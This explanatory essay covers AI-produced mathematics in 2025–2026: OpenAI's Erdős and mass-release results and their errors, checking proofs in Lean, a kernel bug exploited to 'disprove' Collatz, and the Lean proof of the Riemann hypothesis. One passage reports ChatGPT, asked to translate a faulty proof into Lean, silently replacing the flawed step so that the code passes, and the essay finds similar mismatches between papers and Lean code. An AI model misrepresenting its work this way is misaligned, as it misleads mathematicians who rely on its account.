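In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that tracks them. Weil deleted the post after Bloom called it "a dramatic misrepresentation". On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found existing papers that solved the problems.

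GPT-5 had done something useful, since forgotten proofs are hard to find. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Igor Pak of UCLA praises ChatGPT for finding references and connections that Google Scholar misses. But people had found these proofs and written them in prose, some long before. Lean would not have prevented the mistake, because a Lean proof shows that a theorem is true but not who proved it first.

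That same month Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, used ChatGPT on a question that really was open. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov had devised a fast method for finding the lowest point of a function, in which each step depends partly on earlier ones. Nobody had proved that the method always settles at the minimum instead of swinging around it forever. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs that contained correct and interesting pieces. Ryu checked each proof, kept the good parts and put them into the next prompt. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later. Ryu and ChatGPT searched for the proof in prose, and this approach worked because Ryu had the expertise to check every attempt himself. Its speed is therefore limited by how fast experts can read.

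Prose also made it easier for Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues to learn from an AI's proof. They were studying how spheres sit inside certain geometric spaces, and they gave a simple case to two systems built on Gemini. Vakil told Quanta Magazine that the group could follow the resulting proof line by line, and that it revealed a structure they had not seen. This showed them how a much more general argument should go. They sketched that argument, and the AI filled in the details. A formal proof might have given them the same certainty about the simple case, but they would have had to extract the idea from the code.

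Checking proofs by reading them remained the bottleneck as the problems became harder. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof set ten research questions whose answers were unlikely to be in any model's training data, and AI systems solved more than half. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents attempts at all ten and acknowledges that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

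The unit distance result of May 2026 was an AI solution to an open Erdős problem, the kind of result that Weil's post had wrongly claimed. Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that the number of unit-distance pairs among n points grows barely faster than n, more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an internal OpenAI model refuted the conjecture by finding an infinite family of arrangements with n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ above zero.

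Nine outside mathematicians verified the model's prose proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The Lean version came a month later and confirmed a result that experts already believed. Informal reasoning produced a major theorem, and informal checking was enough to establish it. But nine experts is a lot for one proof, and OpenAI was soon producing hundreds of proofs.

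### OpenAI's October 2026 release

OpenAI's next large release, in August, already included Lean. It contained ten results on problems where there had been no progress on the main question for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reports that each result cost less than $2,000 at OpenAI's token prices, and that the company supplied Lean proofs, a paper in prose and a model-written reconstruction of how each proof was developed. The reconstruction draws on reasoning that OpenAI did not publish.

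On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, as some problems account for several papers. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), compiled the next day, lists 73 papers in theoretical computer science under 40 groups of results, for example. An unreleased general model produced the results, and OpenAI said that almost all of them came from a single agent given a single prompt. By comparison, the company's Navier–Stokes solution a month earlier took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to Scientific American, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

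The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. But the three-hour average covers only successes, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If failed attempts took equally long, the total was closer to 32 hours for each problem on which the model made progress.

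The success rate also depends on what counts as success. The 372 problems are about 9% of those tried. Leech and colleagues found in their October 10 tally that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%, so the claimed full solutions cover about 6% of all the problems tried. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which are often the easiest kind to check. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement, so a reader has to follow the whole argument.

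Searching in Lean has solved open problems too. Chaudhuri (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, argues that language models are too unreliable for research unless a proof assistant checks their work. In that study, published in May, the best agent wrote its proofs in Lean and resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. A simpler agent, which alternated between writing Lean and having it checked, solved the same Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest. These rates can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because the problems differ and OpenAI's model was newer. But the results show that formal search was still a workable way to find new results in 2026, at a cost not obviously higher than OpenAI's.

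OpenAI's release also offers only partial support for informal reasoning, because the announcement does not disclose whether the model used Lean while it searched. OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and promised to add Lean proofs "as we obtain them". As of October 10, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. For the rest, the model had finished a prose argument before anyone had a complete formal proof to publish, which supports the claim that informal reasoning can lead the search. The model may still have tested individual steps in Lean.

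The repository's introduction, which Fortnow quotes, included a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The first serious issues appeared within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Fully formalizing the argument in Lean before publication would have exposed the error. By October 10, OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs, and Leech and colleagues regard such repairs as normal for mathematics at this level.

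Seventeen known problems among 722 manuscripts is a low rate, but it reflects only four days of reading. The papers also depend on one another, so an undiscovered mistake in one could undermine others. One of the most important manuscripts concerns a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a single algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and neither had been confirmed by October 10. A mathematician could therefore find no errors in the proof and still not know whether the theorem is true.

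## What a Lean check settles and what it leaves open

A complete Lean proof would remove that doubt, because the kernel checks every result a proof relies on, including results from other new papers. Many of OpenAI's October papers came with Lean code. But a reader still has to find out what the code proves, and in November 2026 Buzzard published four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one that an AI system wrote. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises them:

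1. Does the Lean statement match the statement in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Someone who reads Lean has to compare the formal statement with the intended theorem, as Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem showed. The code also has to compile, which can take a very large machine. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat code, his computer ran out of memory, and he told the company he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile.

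The third question matters because a repository can display the right statement but prove a different one. A file deep inside it might change a key definition so that the theorem becomes trivial, or add an extra axiom. A tool called Comparator guards against this. It takes a short "challenge" file, which contains the statement without a proof, and checks that the repository proves exactly that statement.

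Buzzard reports on Xena that 290 of the theorems in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, and that for about 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. So a paper can come with correct Lean code while its main claim has only a prose proof. Buzzard had no reason to think that the other tests would fail, but as of mid-November nobody had run them systematically.

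### A bug in the kernel

Bugs in the kernel are rare, but one drew attention in July 2026. The Collatz conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" produced with AI assistance, which Lean accepted because of the bug.

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains the mistake in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean lets people define new kinds of mathematical object, and the kernel has to check that each definition makes sense. In one complicated type of definition, some parts disappeared before the kernel checked them. Someone could put nonsense in those parts and derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Normal Lean code could not trigger the bug because another part of Lean catches the nonsense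 first, so the false proof had to send its definition straight to the kernel. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after receiving a short version of the exploit.

The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. The version in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which the proof also exploited. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) criticised relying on a second checker. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later de Moura reported several such cases. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all the mistakes the AI found.

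By October, Lean came with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided a standard form of set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The protection is not absolute, because Lean's official kernel checked that proof and the software that runs con-leche could still have bugs. But a false proof would now have to get past several programs with different weaknesses.

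Lean's underlying logic is a smaller worry. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Thomas Hales (2026) cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that showed how to translate ordinary set theory into a logic close to Lean's, and that logic back into a slightly stronger set theory. Mathematicians who trust set theory therefore have good reason to trust Lean's logic. The Collatz bug was a programming mistake and did not affect the logic.

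### The Lean proof and the paper beside it

Even when a Lean proof passes every test, the prose proof published with it may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of this, which factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a translation into Lean. ChatGPT instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

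This can easily happen when the only goal is code that Lean accepts, because a model can replace a step it cannot translate. Bastounis and colleagues found such replacements in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. The result concerns a fluid under an external force, which the official prize problem allows. OpenAI wrote up the proof in 166 pages of prose, and AI translated it into Lean. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) reports that the Lean verification took 17 hours and estimates that people would have needed 132,800.

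One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function and its derivatives in terms of another function and its derivatives. The paper claims that four extra derivatives of the second function are enough, while the closest Lean theorem requires five, because the two proofs sum different infinite series. For a later bound involving the fluid's pressure, the paper and the Lean version differ in both the inequality and its proof.

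Lean proves the final theorem by a somewhat different argument, so none of this casts doubt on the theorem itself. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the prose proof is wrong either. But a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound elsewhere cannot rely on Lean for it and has to read the paper's argument to check it.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. A textbook might refer to the smallest number with some property when no such number exists. A faithful translator would have to detect this, and no program can do so in every case. Lean may give no warning, because its standard function for finding the smallest number returns 0 when there is none. This result concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often AI mistranslates ordinary mathematics.

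In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified definitions and theorems. Hales lists the project among the milestones of autoformalization, but Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the files and were much less impressed. Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements in one book. Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. Brian Nugent found that the algebraic geometry code proved only what Mathlib already contained.

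Lean had accepted all the code. Meta had also checked whether its translations were faithful, but mainly by using other AI models. As with NVIDIA's graders at the IMO, those models may have been prone to the same errors as the models that produced the work. McCarthy and Nugent each looked at one book, so their findings do not give an error rate for the whole project, and newer models may well do better.

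### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, is the best case so far for relying on Lean alone. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Some zeros are at the negative even numbers and are well understood. The hypothesis states that all the others have real part 1/2.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean. By his account, he and Claude developed the main ideas in ordinary mathematical language, and he steered the argument by analogy with a simpler problem until Claude was well ahead of him. They then formalized the argument in Lean to check the result, which nobody had yet explained. Alpöge published no paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he has yet to master much of the mathematics involved.

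*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an early attempt to map the code, divides the argument into three steps. The first step is the hard one. It uses a great deal of modern number theory to show that certain sums over prime numbers stay below a bound across very long ranges. The second step shows that a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would break this bound, so there are none. The third step uses the symmetry of the nontrivial zeros about the line where the real part is 1/2 to show that none lie on the other side.

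Buzzard had published his four questions eight days earlier, and the Lean community used them as a checklist. The statement was easy to check because it takes one line and was already in Mathlib, so nobody had to trust a definition that Alpöge or Claude had written. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the statement more than a year before the proof.

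The other checks needed computers more than experts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files without an error on the day of the announcement, as he records in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes, and con-leche took just over three. (The con-leche version that came with Lean had declined to judge the proof because it did not support one of the definitions, so Sutherland used a newer one.)

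The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. The tools checked an exported copy that could not run any code, so a malicious program hidden in the files could not have interfered.

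On November 25, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it proves the same five theorems, with identical statements, and that six kernels accepted it. The theorems were already certain, so the new version mainly makes the proof easier to check and study. A more readable edition has 300,000 lines.

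Explaining the proof in prose is taking longer. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide. As of November 22, the guide reduced the hard step to 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. The gap between Lean and prose that Bastounis and colleagues describe will also return as people write such guides, because Lean checks only the code, not explanations of it.

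Another proof appeared on the same day with the opposite problem. Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Masullo had written it in prose without AI, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Torres recounts that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Reasoning models can evidently be very good at finding mistakes in prose. But even if they had found none, Masullo's proof would have been less certain than Alpöge's was within a day.

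### Is correctness enough?

Mathematicians disagree about how much such certainty is worth without understanding. For Hales, what matters in mathematics is its consistency and its reliability in supporting science and civilisation. Bastounis and colleagues quote a September 2026 declaration started by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The declaration argues that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that mass-producing verdicts of true or false could damage the field.

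Bastounis and colleagues made a similar argument in October, using the Riemann hypothesis as their example. They wrote that mathematicians want a proof largely because its ideas might be useful elsewhere, so a correct but incomprehensible Lean proof would be worth less. Six weeks later, Alpöge released something very close to this. According to Torres's summary, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

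Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, raises a more basic objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and does not claim to know that a theorem is true before studying the proof. This is a demanding standard, since most mathematicians have not studied the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and rely on the experts who have. Lean lets them trust a program that anyone can run instead, but it does not give them the experts' understanding.

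Lean may also weaken the incentive to explain proofs, since researchers can put off a clear explanation if credit goes to whoever has working code first. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, says that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. It adds that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

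Formal proof can also help people understand mathematics if the code is well organised, as in the library that Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues want. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop where participants spent five days finishing a formal proof of the prime number theorem, a classic result about how common primes are. Later projects can reuse the definitions and lemmas they added to Lean's library. De Moura says in the article that mathematicians most love how Lean lets them work with people they have never met. Alpöge's original 17 million lines offer few of these benefits, though the shorter version may be a step towards them.

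### Combining the two

Tao has long predicted that mathematicians might work in teams of hundreds and that computers might check their results in place of human referees, according to Quanta Magazine's *Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*. He also imagined software that would translate papers into a formal language and flag any step it could not follow.

Tao knew the difficulty from Polymath, in which many mathematicians worked on a single problem through a blog. According to Quanta Magazine, perhaps the biggest challenge was organising the contributions and making sure they were all correct. Lean can do much of this checking, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. An AI system that is often wrong can therefore still be a useful collaborator, because Lean keeps its wrong proofs out of the final result.

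Tao does not treat a checked proof as the end of the work. On the day Alpöge released his code, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how "digested" they were:

- Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had a human-readable proof that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can blow up in finite time.
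- Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, this time without an external force. People could follow the strategy, which was to compute an approximate solution and then prove that an exact one lies close to it. But the paper still needed proper writing.
- The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis existed only in Lean.

All three results had Lean proofs, so the ranking depends entirely on how well people could read and understand them. Tao notes that the work on fluids used AI heavily but does not say whether the AI searched in prose or in Lean.

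Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026, makes the combination routine. Tao (2026) explains in *Palomar* that each entry needs a Lean proof of any length, a description of the result in ordinary language, and a short challenge file containing the Lean statement. Comparator checks that the proof establishes exactly the statement in the challenge file. A language model then judges whether the description matches that statement.

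This second check is weaker, since Meta also relied mainly on AI models to judge whether its textbook translations were faithful. But the challenge file is short and meant for human readers, so a mathematician who knows some Lean can compare it with the description without reading the proof. Tao, who serves on Palomar's scientific advisory board, stresses that the registry is not a peer-reviewed journal. Its checks fall well short of human review for novelty, interest and accuracy.
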